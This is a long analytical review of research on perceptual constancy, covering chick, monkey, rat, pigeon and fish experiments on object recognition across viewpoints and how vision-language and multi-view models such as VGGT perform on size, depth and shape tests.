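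In *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, Wood (2016) found that chicks developed object recognition when their surroundings changed smoothly over time, but that recognition was impaired when they did not. *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects* (2018) makes a stronger claim in its title. "Requires" seems too strong, because about half of the chicks that saw three abruptly changing images still recognised the object from new viewpoints, although they had never seen an object move smoothly. They did worse than the chicks in the 2013 study, but they had also seen fewer images and a narrower range of views, and the difference was only just significant.

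These results fit the training-signal account, but they don't rule out the alternative, that the learner builds a model of the object. Smooth motion helps an animal link successive views, but it also carries information about solid shape. *Mom's shadow* reports that newly hatched chicks can recognise familiar shapes from patterns of dots that look solid only when they move. Jerky motion could therefore also hinder a chick that is building a model, by depriving it of the evidence it needs to work out the object's shape.

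The content of the images matters as well as their timing. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks that saw only a line drawing of an object performed at chance even after more than 100 hours with it. Chicks raised with an object that had surface features learned to recognise it from new viewpoints.

Wood's chicks may also have seen a series of stills, even in the "smooth" condition. His videos ran at 24 images a second, which people see as continuous motion, but some chicks can detect flicker at up to about 115 cycles a second. An experimenter in Trento, Italy, raised this possibility after failing to reproduce a related finding of Wood's, that chicks prefer slowly turning objects to fast ones. The Trento chicks preferred the fast object or showed no clear preference, and lowering the frame rate from 120 to 24 images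 a second didn't reverse this result. Preferring an object is different from being able to recognise it, so the Trento result doesn't overturn the rearing experiments, but it makes it more important to replicate them in another laboratory on faster screens.

### Swapping objects during an eye movement

A better test of the training-signal account is to give an animal false information about which views belong together. Nuo Li and James DiCarlo did this with monkeys in 2008. They recorded from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in primates, where many neurons respond more to some objects than to others. These neurons often keep their preferences when the objects move to another part of the visual field, which neuroscientists call tolerance to position.

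*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes the method. A macaque looked at a blank screen until an object appeared above or below the point where it was looking, then moved its eyes to the object. Normally, this gives the brain two views of one object in quick succession, first at the edge of vision and then at the centre. At one of the two positions, the experimenters replaced the object with a different one while the eyes were moving. At the other position, they kept the object the same as a control.

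Suppose a neuron responds strongly to object P and weakly to object N. If P above the centre of gaze is regularly followed by N at the centre, a learner that links successive views will start to treat P in the upper position like N. The neuron's preference for P should therefore weaken there, but not in the lower position. As this predicts, Li and DiCarlo found that neurons became less selective for the object they had preferred at the position where the objects were swapped, and some reversed their preference. Wood and Wood note that such changes can appear after as little as an hour in an altered visual world.

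The control used the same neurons and the same objects, which rules out fatigue or boredom with P, since either would have reduced the response to P in both positions. The monkey did not need a reward for confusing the objects, because the order of the images was enough. The training-signal account predicts this kind of error, whereas a learner that started with a correct model of the objects and kept it should have treated the swap as one object replacing another.

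The experiment tested tolerance to position in adult animals, so it doesn't show how that tolerance first develops. The changes it found in single neurons also don't mean that the monkeys mistook one object for another. Two later studies extend the result. Li and DiCarlo (2015), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, report that unrewarded experience also changes neurons' tolerance to the size of an object's image. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, used a model of changes in single neurons to predict how similar experience alters people's ability to recognise objects.

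The monkey experiment shows directly that timing acts as a training signal, at least in adults. The chick results make it likely that timing also matters when recognition first develops, but they can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of missing shape information.

Object permanence is one case in which false experience did not have this effect. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which chicks lived in a virtual world where hidden objects did not stay where they had gone out of sight. After thousands of such events and no normal ones, the chicks still behaved as though hidden objects persisted. This expectation may be partly in place at hatching. One suggestion is that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina before birth or hatching prepare the brain for objects that persist. But experience also matters, since chicks in other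 experiments failed to develop object permanence when they grew up with objects that moved along broken paths.

### Rats and pigeons

In 2009 Davide Zoccolan and his colleagues trained adult rats to tell apart two computer-drawn solid objects on a monitor. The rats learned the task with a limited set of sizes and rotations, but they also recognised the objects in combinations of size and rotation they had not seen, so they had not simply memorised the rewarded pictures.

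This experiment varied the size of the pictures, but it didn't test size constancy. The rats saw the objects on a monitor, where a larger picture could represent either a nearer object or a bigger one. To earn a reward, a rat had to ignore the picture's size, which doesn't help it judge how big an object is. The same caution applies to the neurons that tolerate changes in image size.

*Avian Visual Cognition* describes experiments in which three groups of pigeons learned to identify objects and then saw them in new orientations. Accuracy was highest for the orientations they had trained on and fell on either side of them. Even at the most extreme orientations, it stayed above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The birds clearly recognised something, but the decline means their recognition depended on the view. Wood and Wood's chicks showed no decline with angle, but the two experiments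 differ in so many ways that this is hardly evidence of a difference between chickens and pigeons.

Rewards affect what pigeons learn about views. In one experiment, their recognition of an object across viewpoints depended on how well each view predicted a reward. In another, pigeons trained with many views, which usually makes recognition of new views robust. But they failed to develop view-invariant recognition when the objects also differed in a conspicuous measurable property that was enough to solve the task. The pigeons seem to have learned whatever earned food, even when it wasn't the object's shape.

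In *Promoting rotational-invariance in object recognition despite experience with only a single view*, Soto and Wasserman tested this idea further by varying a single view of an object in simpler ways than rotation, such as changing its size. If some features of the picture survive both these changes and a turn in depth, rewards should teach the animal to rely on them. Both pigeons and people became better at recognising the rotated object, though neither had seen it turn. This counts against the common assumption that an animal must see several sides of an object to learn to recognise it when it turns. Linking successive views of a turning object is therefore only one way an animal can acquire tolerance to rotation.

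### Fish

Experiments with fish give mixed results that depend heavily on the objects used. *Visual Perception of Photographs of Rotated 3D Objects in Goldfish (Carassius auratus)* (Wegman, Morrison and colleagues, 2022) reviews the earlier studies and adds a new one. In the table, rotation *in the picture plane* turns an image like the hand of a clock, which leaves the same features visible, while rotation *in depth* brings new surfaces into view.

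| Fish | Objects and rotation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | Black-and-white rectangles, picture plane | Success up to 30°, failure at 40–45° |
| Goldfish | Black-and-white squares, picture plane | Failure at 45° |
| Goldfish | Line drawings of a turtle and a frog, picture plane | Success at 4 of 7 new angles |
| Goldfish | Coloured plastic turtle and frog, picture plane and depth | Success at all angles, best at the trained view for turns in depth |
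| Goldfish | Colour photographs of the same models, picture plane and depth | Success at all angles |
| Cichlids | Plastic animals, picture plane and depth | Success except at 90° about one axis |
| Archerfish | Human faces, depth | Success overall, but slower and less accurate with rotation; 2 of 6 fish failed at 90° |
| Medaka | Faces of male medaka, upside down | Slower recognition or failure |

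Wegman and colleagues trained six goldfish to tap a photograph of either a turtle or a frog. The fish already knew plastic models of both from an earlier study. They chose correctly 88.0 per cent of the time when tested with rotated photographs, compared with 92.6 per cent for the models themselves. Accuracy did not differ significantly between angles, which would suggest that the fish recognised the animals regardless of viewpoint. However, they responded faster to pictures turned by 180 degrees than to those turned by 90, so the view still made some difference.

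Colour provides a simpler explanation for most of this. The turtle was green and grey, and the frog was yellow and red. These colours remain visible however the model turns, so a fish could succeed by always tapping the green one. In two earlier studies with black-and-white images, goldfish averaged 67.6 and 69.0 per cent. Wegman and colleagues acknowledge that their fish may have relied on colour. The results with photographs are good evidence that goldfish can recognise something from different views, but they do little to show that the fish perceive its shape as unchanged.

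### Size constancy outside mammals

Sperandio lists ducks and pigeons among the species in which researchers have reported size constancy, and Cohen adds goldfish. How strongly these reports support size constancy depends on whether the experimenters made physical size and image size conflict. Suppose a duck learns to choose a 4 cm disc over a 2 cm disc when both are equally far away. The experimenter then moves the larger disc to 90 cm and the smaller one to 30 cm, so that the larger disc has the smaller image (about 2.5 degrees, compared with 3.8). If the duck still chooses the larger disc, it has not relied on image size. The experiment would also need trials with the smaller disc farther away, so that the duck couldn't succeed by always choosing the more distant disc.

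The viewpoint experiments did not test size constancy. Wood's chicks could recognise their object without judging its size, and the goldfish only had to tell a frog from a turtle. A species' ability to recognise objects from different viewpoints is therefore weak evidence that it has size constancy.

### What similar abilities in many species show

When several species pass tests of object constancy, their results may not be independent evidence for a shared model of the world. Distant species could share the ability because they inherited it from a common ancestor, because they face the same physical world, or because they learn from the same kind of experience. Experimenters also tend to use similar tests, usually a choice between two objects, which can make different abilities look alike.

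The evidence for inheritance comes mainly from comparing birds with mammals, whose last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. Wood and Wood argue that the two groups process visual information with related brain circuits, although the cells form layers in mammals and clusters in birds. *Mom's shadow* suggests that because both chicks and mammals can see solid shape from motion, the ability may have a common evolutionary origin. These similarities are suggestive, but related circuits can do different jobs. Birds and mammals may also have inherited a way of learning rather than a finished ability. Soto and Wasserman's finding that people and pigeons benefit from the same training fits that possibility well.

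More distantly related animals would provide a stronger test. Researchers have studied object constancy in bees and octopuses, whose eyes evolved largely separately from those of vertebrates. If these animals pass tests that exclude colour and single features as cues, they and vertebrates probably did not inherit the whole ability from a common ancestor. It would still be unclear whether they converged because they face the same world or because they receive similar training signals.

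Those two explanations are hard to separate outside the laboratory. Solid objects usually last longer than any one view of them, so successive views usually show the same object. An animal that learns from the timing of views will therefore end up with much the same invariances as one that evolved correct assumptions about objects. The chicks raised with fast-turning objects or line drawings, and the pigeons whose recognition depended on which views predicted food, are evidence that the physical world alone does not explain these invariances. If it did, the details of an animal's early experience should matter little as long as it could see its object clearly.

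Experimenters can use artificial worlds to separate the explanations, because they can make the training signal conflict with how objects normally behave. So far, the results differ between abilities. The monkeys' neurons changed to reflect a false association between two objects, while the chicks continued to expect hidden objects to persist despite thousands of counterexamples. Part of the difference may come from age, species or method. Evolution may also fix some expectations about objects more firmly than others, in which case neither a shared signal nor a shared model would explain every constancy an animal has.

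## Asking vision-language models about size and shape

A vision-language model is a network that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers can ask it which of two objects is bigger, just as they would ask an adult, so they don't have to infer the answer from looking times or from which screen a chick approaches. But these models have also learned from an enormous amount of writing, so they can often use facts about the world to answer correctly without judging anything from the picture.

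### ConstancyBench

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models on size, shape and colour constancy in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*. Most of the questions in their test set, ConstancyBench, use photographs or videos, and some adapt classic psychology experiments. Their standard example of size constancy is a distant car that people see as no smaller than a near one, and their example for shape is a round plate seen at an angle. In one colour question, the model sees a bridge by day and by night and has to say whether the bridge's actual colour has changed, which it has not.

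Sun and colleagues report 253 experiments in one place and 236 in another. The larger figure matches their count of source materials, but they probably scored 236, because individual models' results fit a set of 156 size, 50 colour and 30 shape questions. The table shows the average accuracy and how it rises with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

| Constancy | Mean accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters | R² |
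|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.723 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Colour | 0.588 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Size | 0.584 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

For size, the fitted line rises from about 0.45 at one billion parameters to 0.71 at 100 billion. Parameter count accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation between models (R² = 0.31).

These averages are hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues report neither a chance level nor a human score. If every size question had two possible answers, guessing would score 0.5 and an average of 0.584 would be barely better, but if every question had four, the same average would be well above chance. The average also doesn't show how much the questions varied in difficulty. About 94 per cent of the models answered the easiest size question correctly, but only 11 per cent answered the hardest. Without human scores, we can't tell whether models fail the hardest questions because they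 lack constancy or because the questions are confusing.

The best models did much better than the average. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.929 on size and 0.967 on shape, and Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5-VL model scored 0.897 and 0.933. All of these models are now old.

### Is shape easier, and does size come later?

Sun and colleagues conclude that shape constancy is easier for models than size constancy, but their scores show only that models did better on their 30 shape questions than on their 156 size questions. To compare the two abilities, they would have needed questions of matched difficulty, such as ones that people find equally hard. They also suggest that models answer the shape questions using simple geometric shortcuts. If so, the high shape scores may not reflect constancy at all.

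They also claim that the models mirror human development. They write that infants acquire shape constancy early, by interacting with objects, and size and colour constancy later, but they cite no infant study for this order. Slater's findings contradict it, since newborns showed both shape and size constancy before they could handle anything. Children's judgements of distant objects do improve later, but this does not mean that size constancy starts later than shape constancy. Comparing finished models also provides little evidence about development. To study that, researchers would have to test one model repeatedly during its training.

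Sun and colleagues also report a steep gain in size constancy beyond about 10 to 13 billion parameters and compare it to a phase transition. But the relationship they fitted is a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count, which has no threshold in it. The 155 models also differ in their training data, design and age, so a larger model may do better for reasons other than its size. Models from the same family are more comparable, and their size scores show no common threshold:

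| Family | 3–4 billion | 7–8 billion | 26 billion | 72–78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.532 | 0.577 | no model | 0.897 |
| InternVL2 | 0.673 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.635 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.558 | 0.519 | 0.654 | 0.782 |

InternVL2 doesn't improve between 4 and 76 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL improves a lot, but with no model between 7 and 72 billion, we can't tell whether the improvement is sudden.

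### Right answers from general knowledge

Suppose a photograph shows a distant car and a cup close to the camera, and the cup's image is larger. A model that answers "the car is bigger" may have corrected for distance, or it may have relied only on a learned association between cars and large size. *SpatiaLab* (2026), another set of questions for vision-language models, includes comparisons of this kind, such as a faraway car and a nearby bicycle. People also use familiar size, as the enlarged playing card showed, but a question that can be answered from familiar size alone doesn't test whether the model combined image size with distance.

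Knowledge can also override what a picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. When a bird had three legs, the models counted them correctly only about 1 per cent of the time, although they had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Vo and colleagues also altered six classic illusions so that the usual answer became false. The models performed at chance across the original and altered figures combined.

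### Illusions with the usual answer made false

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because one is surrounded by large discs and the other by small ones. A model can answer "they are equal" because it has measured them or because it recognises the figure from a textbook. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated these possibilities with 27 illusions. They made altered versions in which the discs or lines really did differ, and control pictures without the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. They asked about each picture twice, once whether the two things were the same and once whether they were different, and gave credit only when both answers were right.

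GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 91.72 per cent on the original illusions and 4.45 per cent on the altered ones. On the controls, its score fell from 96.55 to 52.24 per cent when the researchers introduced a real difference. So it had some trouble detecting differences even without the illusion, but much more when the figure was a famous one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, showed no such drop, scoring 45.52 per cent on the originals and 50.66 per cent on the altered figures.

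The researchers then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the objects carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's score rose by 64 points on altered figures but fell by 84 points on the originals. This is poor evidence of careful comparison, because a model that had merely switched its default answer from "same" to "different" would produce much the same pattern. The researchers nevertheless take the gain on altered figures as evidence that GPT-5 could detect the differences all along.

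*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the illusion, so that a bias towards answering "top" or "left" would not be mistaken for susceptibility to it. When asked which line was *actually* longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time, and Haiku gave it 3 or 13 per cent of the time, depending on whether it could reason before answering. When asked which line *looked* longer, the models gave illusory answers again, even after the prompt had stated the truth.

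Holaday's participants also gave different answers about the object and about its image, but they could not fully suppress constancy. These models can apparently describe what is on the page when asked. Their answers about appearance are harder to interpret, because the models may have learned how people describe such figures. For some illusions they clearly relied on recognition. The Ouchi pattern is a still image that seems to people to move, and the models described it as moving or shimmering even in a control version without this effect.

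One of the figures, Roger Shepard's drawing of two tables, tests how shape is judged at a slant. The tabletops have identical outlines on the page, but one looks longer because people see it as stretching away from them. When asked which looked longer, the Claude models chose the same table as people do in at least 91 per cent of the answers that chose one, and their choice switched when the drawing was reversed. They may therefore be treating the outlines as slanted surfaces. In the Ponzo illusion, however, people see the upper of two equal bars between converging lines as longer, and Sonnet showed no preference for that bar. Many psychologists explain this illusion by size constancy, so a model that generally corrected for depth should respond to it too.

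### Judging which object is nearer

To judge size from an image alone, a model needs some information about distance. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) found that the models it tested, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5, did not order objects by depth significantly better than chance. Newer models do much better on photographs. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) reports that on CV-Bench, a set of questions about everyday scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the nearer of two objects 98.2 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash 95.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 95.0 per cent. The two studies used different pictures, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

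A model can also score well on photographs by using a rule of thumb. Things farther away on the ground usually appear higher in a picture, so a model can often pick the nearer object by choosing the lower one. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, divided questions from existing tests by whether this rule gave the right answer. The rule worked for 81 per cent of the depth questions in one test, EmbSpatial-Bench. The large open model Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3 per cent on those questions and 41.7 per cent on the ones where the rule failed. Min and colleagues also built artificial scenes inside a tunnel, where objects could sit on the walls and ceiling as well as the floor. The open models they tested still tended to treat higher objects as farther away.

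Apparent size can mislead models in the same way. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) found that an object's size in the picture and how high it sits there both swayed depth judgements across several model families, although the models' internal representations still contained the correct depth order.

The three newer models still have some of this weakness. On CV-Bench they were 10 to 22 percentage points less accurate when the lower object was the farther one. But when Dan put objects on pedestals in rendered scenes, so that judging by height would give the wrong answer, they each got 15 or 16 of 16 questions right, so they evidently don't rely on height alone. Dan suggests that their errors with photographs may come from scenes where it is hard to see what the objects are standing on.

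### Comparing sizes across distance

The main part of Dan's study is the closest thing to a size-matching experiment for recent models. The scenes contain plain cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones of random sizes, so knowing how big such things usually are does not help. A model sees one picture and judges whether a statement about the scene is true. For each type of statement, a model that only compared sizes or positions in the picture would score exactly 50 per cent.

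In one scene, a pink cube stands nearer the camera than a gap between two other objects. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap is 60, but on the ground the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85. Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit through the gap. When Dan also gave them a map of the scene from above, all three answered correctly.

Picture size had the largest effect on questions about fitting through gaps. When picture size gave the right answer, the models were correct at least 90 per cent of the time. The table shows their scores when picture size gave the wrong answer, as ranges over three levels of difficulty. It also includes a simple formula that scales each width by its distance but ignores slant.

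| | Too wide to fit, but looks narrow enough | Fits, but looks too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 87–97% | 3–17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80–87% | 50–73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47–50% | 10–27% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33–63% | 47–70% |

The first column is the better test of size constancy, because the object is farther away than the gap and a model has to allow for the distance to see that the object is too wide. Opus 5.5 mostly did so, while the other two often judged by size in the image. In the second column, the gap usually runs away from the camera, so its image is foreshortened and correcting for distance alone is not enough. Each score at one level of difficulty comes from only 30 questions, so its margin of error is up to 18 points, but the difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 is larger than that.

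Judging which of two objects was taller was easier. Picture height had no clear effect on Opus 5.5. When picture height was misleading, the other two models were about 17 points less accurate at the middle level of difficulty, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

All of these results come from models set to reason only briefly. With more reasoning, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading questions about gaps rose from 33 to 57 per cent. When Dan gave the models the objects' coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, all three answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly. Their difficulty was therefore in recovering the layout from the picture, not in the wording or logic of the questions.

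Dan also asked the models to give every object's position as seen from above. Their layouts mostly put the objects in the right depth order but squeezed the distances between them. Dan measured the squeezing with Thouless's logarithmic version of the constancy ratio, where 0 means the layout copies the picture's proportions and 1 means it matches the true ones. Opus 5.5 scored about 0.6 on both the medium and hard scenes. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 and 0.12, and Gemini scored 0.07 and 0.37.

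Dan estimates a value of roughly 0.5 for people, based on earlier experiments in which they viewed real objects on the ground with one eye. Opus 5.5 therefore corrects for depth about as much as people do, though the comparison is rough because nobody has tested people on these pictures.

There is some evidence that the models don't answer questions and draw layouts from the same internal model of the scene. If they did, each model's mistakes on individual questions should match the distortions in its drawings. On the misleading questions about gaps, Dan found only a weak relationship, with correlations between −0.18 and +0.23. With just 60 such questions for each model, though, Dan could have missed a moderate relationship.

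## Testing models on the same object seen from different viewpoints

Researchers can also test constancy without asking a question in words, by showing a model pictures of an object from several sides and checking from its outputs or internal activity whether it treats them as the same object. General knowledge helps the model much less in these tests, especially when the objects are nonsense shapes with no name or usual size. But researchers must choose how to turn the network's numbers into an answer, and that choice affects the score.

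### Familiar objects in strange poses

Image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, did very badly when familiar objects appeared in unusual positions. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, on renderings of detailed 3D computer models of 30 things found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. When the objects stood upright at a moderate distance, the classifier named 83 per cent of the renderings correctly, which showed that they were realistic enough for it. When the researchers chose each object's rotation and position at random, the median score for the 30 objects was 3.09 per cent. Turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the classifier recognised sometimes made it misclassify the object.

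The objects' positions varied randomly as well as their rotation, so some objects were far from the camera. Most of the objects the classifier identified correctly were near the camera. But the classifier did much better with ball-like objects, which look similar from every side. This suggests that rotation caused much of the failure.

Over 99 per cent of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. About 75 per cent fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset. If AlexNet and ResNet-50 also failed on about 97 per cent of random poses, their errors would overlap almost completely with Inception-v3's by chance, so the overlap would be weak evidence that similar training produces the same weaknesses.

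Alcorn and colleagues then added the misclassified poses to the training pictures, but the network still did not generalise well to odd poses of other objects in the same categories, such as a different bus.

In all of these failures, the model names the object incorrectly. But a classifier could represent two views of a bus as the same object and still give both the wrong name. To test for constancy, researchers need to compare the model's representations of the two views.

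### The odd-one-out task

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two pictures showed the same object or different ones. Their response time rose steadily with the angle between the two views. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MOCHI, a test set built on a related task. Each trial has three pictures. A and A′ show one object from different viewpoints, and the participant has to pick B, which shows another object. In some trials, people instead see a sample picture and choose which of two others shows the same object.

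The set contains more than 2,000 of these triplets, from four sources:

- colour photographs of real things and of "greebles", which are invented shapes, with the two objects either very similar or easy to tell apart
- grey animals, chairs, planes and faces placed on random backgrounds
- everyday objects such as lamps and cars without any surface texture, where both objects in a trial belong to the same category
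- nonsense shapes that a computer program generated

Trials from the last two sources are the hardest to solve by shortcuts. If both objects are untextured chairs, a model can't tell them apart by colour or category. None of the trials tests size constancy, because the objects differ in shape or surface, not just in size.

Bonnen and colleagues rescale accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The normalised score is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the proportion of correct answers and c is the proportion expected from guessing. With three pictures to choose from, c is one third. The more than 500 people in the study were right 85 per cent of the time on average, a normalised score of about 0.78.

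The best image model, DINOv2-Giant, scored 0.44. It belongs to a family of Meta models trained by self-supervised learning on photographs. The CLIP models, trained to match pictures with captions, scored between 0.23 and 0.33, and the MAE models, trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, were at chance. A thirteenfold increase in DINOv2's parameters raised its score only from 0.33 to 0.44. DINOv2 came close to people on some kinds of trial, such as the planes, but the models fell to chance on others where people still did fairly well, including photographs of very similar real objects.

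The gap may exist because image models resemble the first stage of human vision but lack a later stage that compares the objects part by part. In earlier experiments, people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second did only about as well as image models, and so did people with damage to the brain structures that combine information from successive glances. In the MOCHI data, people also took longer on the trials where DINOv2 did worst.

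### What VGGT learns to predict

DINOv2 and CLIP learn from images of unrelated scenes and process each image separately. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tests multi-view models, which train on several images of the same scene and predict depth and camera position. The paper tests DUSt3R, MASt3R, Pi3 and VGGT, with most of the analysis on VGGT.

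Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, describe how the model works. A DINOv2 encoder first turns each image into a grid of embeddings, one for each small patch. The rest of the network alternates between two kinds of layer, 24 of each. One kind combines information within a single image, and the other combines information across all the images. From the result, VGGT predicts:

- where each camera was, which way it pointed and its field of view
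- the depth of every pixel, meaning its distance from the camera
- a *point map*, which gives every pixel's location in three dimensions, measured from the first camera
- where a chosen point in one image appears in the others

During training, the model receives between 2 and 24 images of one scene, and the training program corrects all four predictions against known values.

This training signal directly rewards a form of constancy. Suppose two photographs show the 10 cm cube on a table, one from 1 m away and one from 2 m. A corner visible in both appears at a different pixel in each, but the correct entry in the point map is the same location both times. Training also penalizes the model when it fails to match the corner across the two photographs.

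The training signal does not reward knowledge of absolute size. Doubling the size of the cube and table, and their distance from the camera, would leave the photographs unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore divide all the distances in a scene by the average distance of its points from the first camera, and train the model to predict the scaled values. The original scene and the doubled one then have the same correct answer. VGGT can learn that one cube in a scene is twice as big as another, but not that either is 10 cm across.

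### Getting an answer from the model's confidence

VGGT was not built to find the odd one out, and Bonnen and colleagues did not train it to. They used a number that the model already produces, its confidence in the depth of each pixel. In simplified form, the training penalty for one pixel is

c × e − α log c,

where e is the error in the predicted depth, c is the confidence and α is a fixed positive number. High confidence makes an error more costly, but low confidence carries a cost of its own through the second term. For a given error, the penalty is smallest when c = α/e. The model therefore does best if it halves its confidence whenever it should expect twice the error.

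To choose the odd picture in a triplet, the researchers gave VGGT the pictures two at a time and averaged its confidence for each pair. They picked the picture whose two pairs had the lowest average confidence, which is always the one left out of the pair with the highest confidence. If A and A′ score 8, A and B score 5, and A′ and B score 6, the odd picture is B.

The method assumes that a second view of the same surface helps the model estimate depth, while a view of a different object does not. This is plausible, but it makes confidence an indirect measure of whether two images show the same object. Each set of training images came from a single scene, so training never required VGGT to identify two images as showing different things.

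### Accuracy, difficulty and reaction time

Averaged over 21 groups of trials, VGGT's normalised accuracy was 83.0 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for people and 28.5 per cent for DINOv2-Large, whose encoder VGGT uses. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The human data came from more than 300 paid online participants, who typically took three or four seconds to answer, so "human-level" here means the level of an average person working fairly quickly.

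The score for DINOv2-Large depends on the method. It was 40 per cent in 2024, when Bonnen and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell pairs of embeddings of the same object from pairs of different objects, and 28.5 per cent in 2026, when they chose the picture with the lowest cosine similarity to the other two. As the example of the two cubes showed, cosine similarity can be low even when an embedding represents an object correctly, so the lower score probably understates what DINOv2 encodes. But even 40 per cent is less than half of VGGT's score.

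Bonnen and colleagues also tested whether the trials that were hard for VGGT were also hard for people. For each trial, they calculated how much more confident the model was about the pair it chose as matching than about the other two pairs, then sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People were right 63.0 per cent of the time in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5 per cent in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between the margin and human accuracy was 0.83. It would be lower for single trials, because averaging within groups removes most of the random variation.

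For reaction time, they used a different measure, the *solution layer*. At each of the 24 stages of the network that follow the encoder, they compared the patch embeddings of the pictures and noted which picture was least similar to the others. The solution layer is the earliest stage at which this picture is the correct answer and remains so at every later stage. People took about 3.2 seconds on the group of trials they answered fastest and 4.2 seconds on the slowest. Their reaction time rose by about 31 milliseconds with each additional layer the model needed, and the correlation between the two was 0.796.

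When the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation fell to 0.159. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which comes from averages over about 19 groups of trials. The p-value for the 0.159 correlation implies roughly 1,500 data points, which suggests that it comes from single trials and so includes much more noise. Even so, a correlation of 0.159 means that the solution layer explains only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in reaction time that confidence doesn't explain.

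Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that VGGT's times may match people's because the same trials are hard for both, and not because both use the same algorithm. People move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, whereas VGGT processes each pair in a single pass and has no equivalent of the sharp centre of human vision. Very similar objects or very different viewpoints would make the task harder for almost any method. The 2024 results support the explanation based on shared difficulty, because DINOv2 also tended to fail on the trials that people found hard (a correlation of 0.35 across single trials), although it did far worse overall. Finding the same trials hard is therefore weak evidence that a model solves the task as people do.

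### Is multi-view learning enough?

Bonnen and colleagues conclude that multi-view learning is enough for human-level perception of three-dimensional shape. They see this as support for empiricism, the view that perception comes from general learning and experience and needs no built-in knowledge of objects. Their result shows that a network can match people on this task without built-in rules about objects, but several things besides multi-view learning may have contributed to its performance.

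One reason for doubt is that the other three multi-view models fell short of people. Wang and colleagues describe the training data of one of them, MASt3R, as broadly comparable to VGGT's in size and variety, so learning from several views was not enough in its case. VGGT's design may matter, and so may its training on many images at once. Alternatively, the other models may represent shape as well as VGGT does, but their confidence may be a poorer guide to it, since each model calculates confidence differently.

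VGGT also benefits from its DINOv2 encoder, which had already learned from a large collection of single photographs. When Wang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple untrained layer, the model did worse and was less stable in training. DINOv2's low score on MOCHI shows that the encoder isn't enough by itself, but no one has shown that VGGT could reach human level without it.

VGGT also differs from DINOv2 in two ways. It has learned about geometry, and it processes both pictures together, so parts of one object can be matched against the picture of the other. DINOv2 summarises each picture separately, and only the summaries are compared. A better control would be a network that processes pictures in pairs but has learned from something other than geometry, and Bonnen and colleagues didn't test one. The other multi-view models also combine information across pictures, so their lower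 scores suggest that combining it is not sufficient either.

VGGT's training signal is also much richer than an infant's. Bonnen and colleagues compare its depth and camera data to what people get from stereo vision and from sensing their own movement. They note, however, that the depth training does not faithfully reproduce stereo cues, and that the camera positions are in one fixed frame for the whole scene, whereas an animal senses movement relative to itself. The correct answers used to train VGGT came from depth sensors, computer-generated scenes and programs that reconstruct scenes using explicit geometry, so some of its training data depended on built-in geometry even if the network had none.

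Wang and colleagues tested how much each part of the training signal matters for reconstructing scenes. With the full signal, the average error in the point map was 0.709. It rose to 0.834 when they removed camera predictions from training, to 0.790 without point tracking and to 0.727 without depth. Repeating this test with MOCHI would show whether the same signals matter for recognising objects, and in particular whether the model needs to be trained to match points across images. If its score fell sharply without that training, this would support the training-signal explanation.

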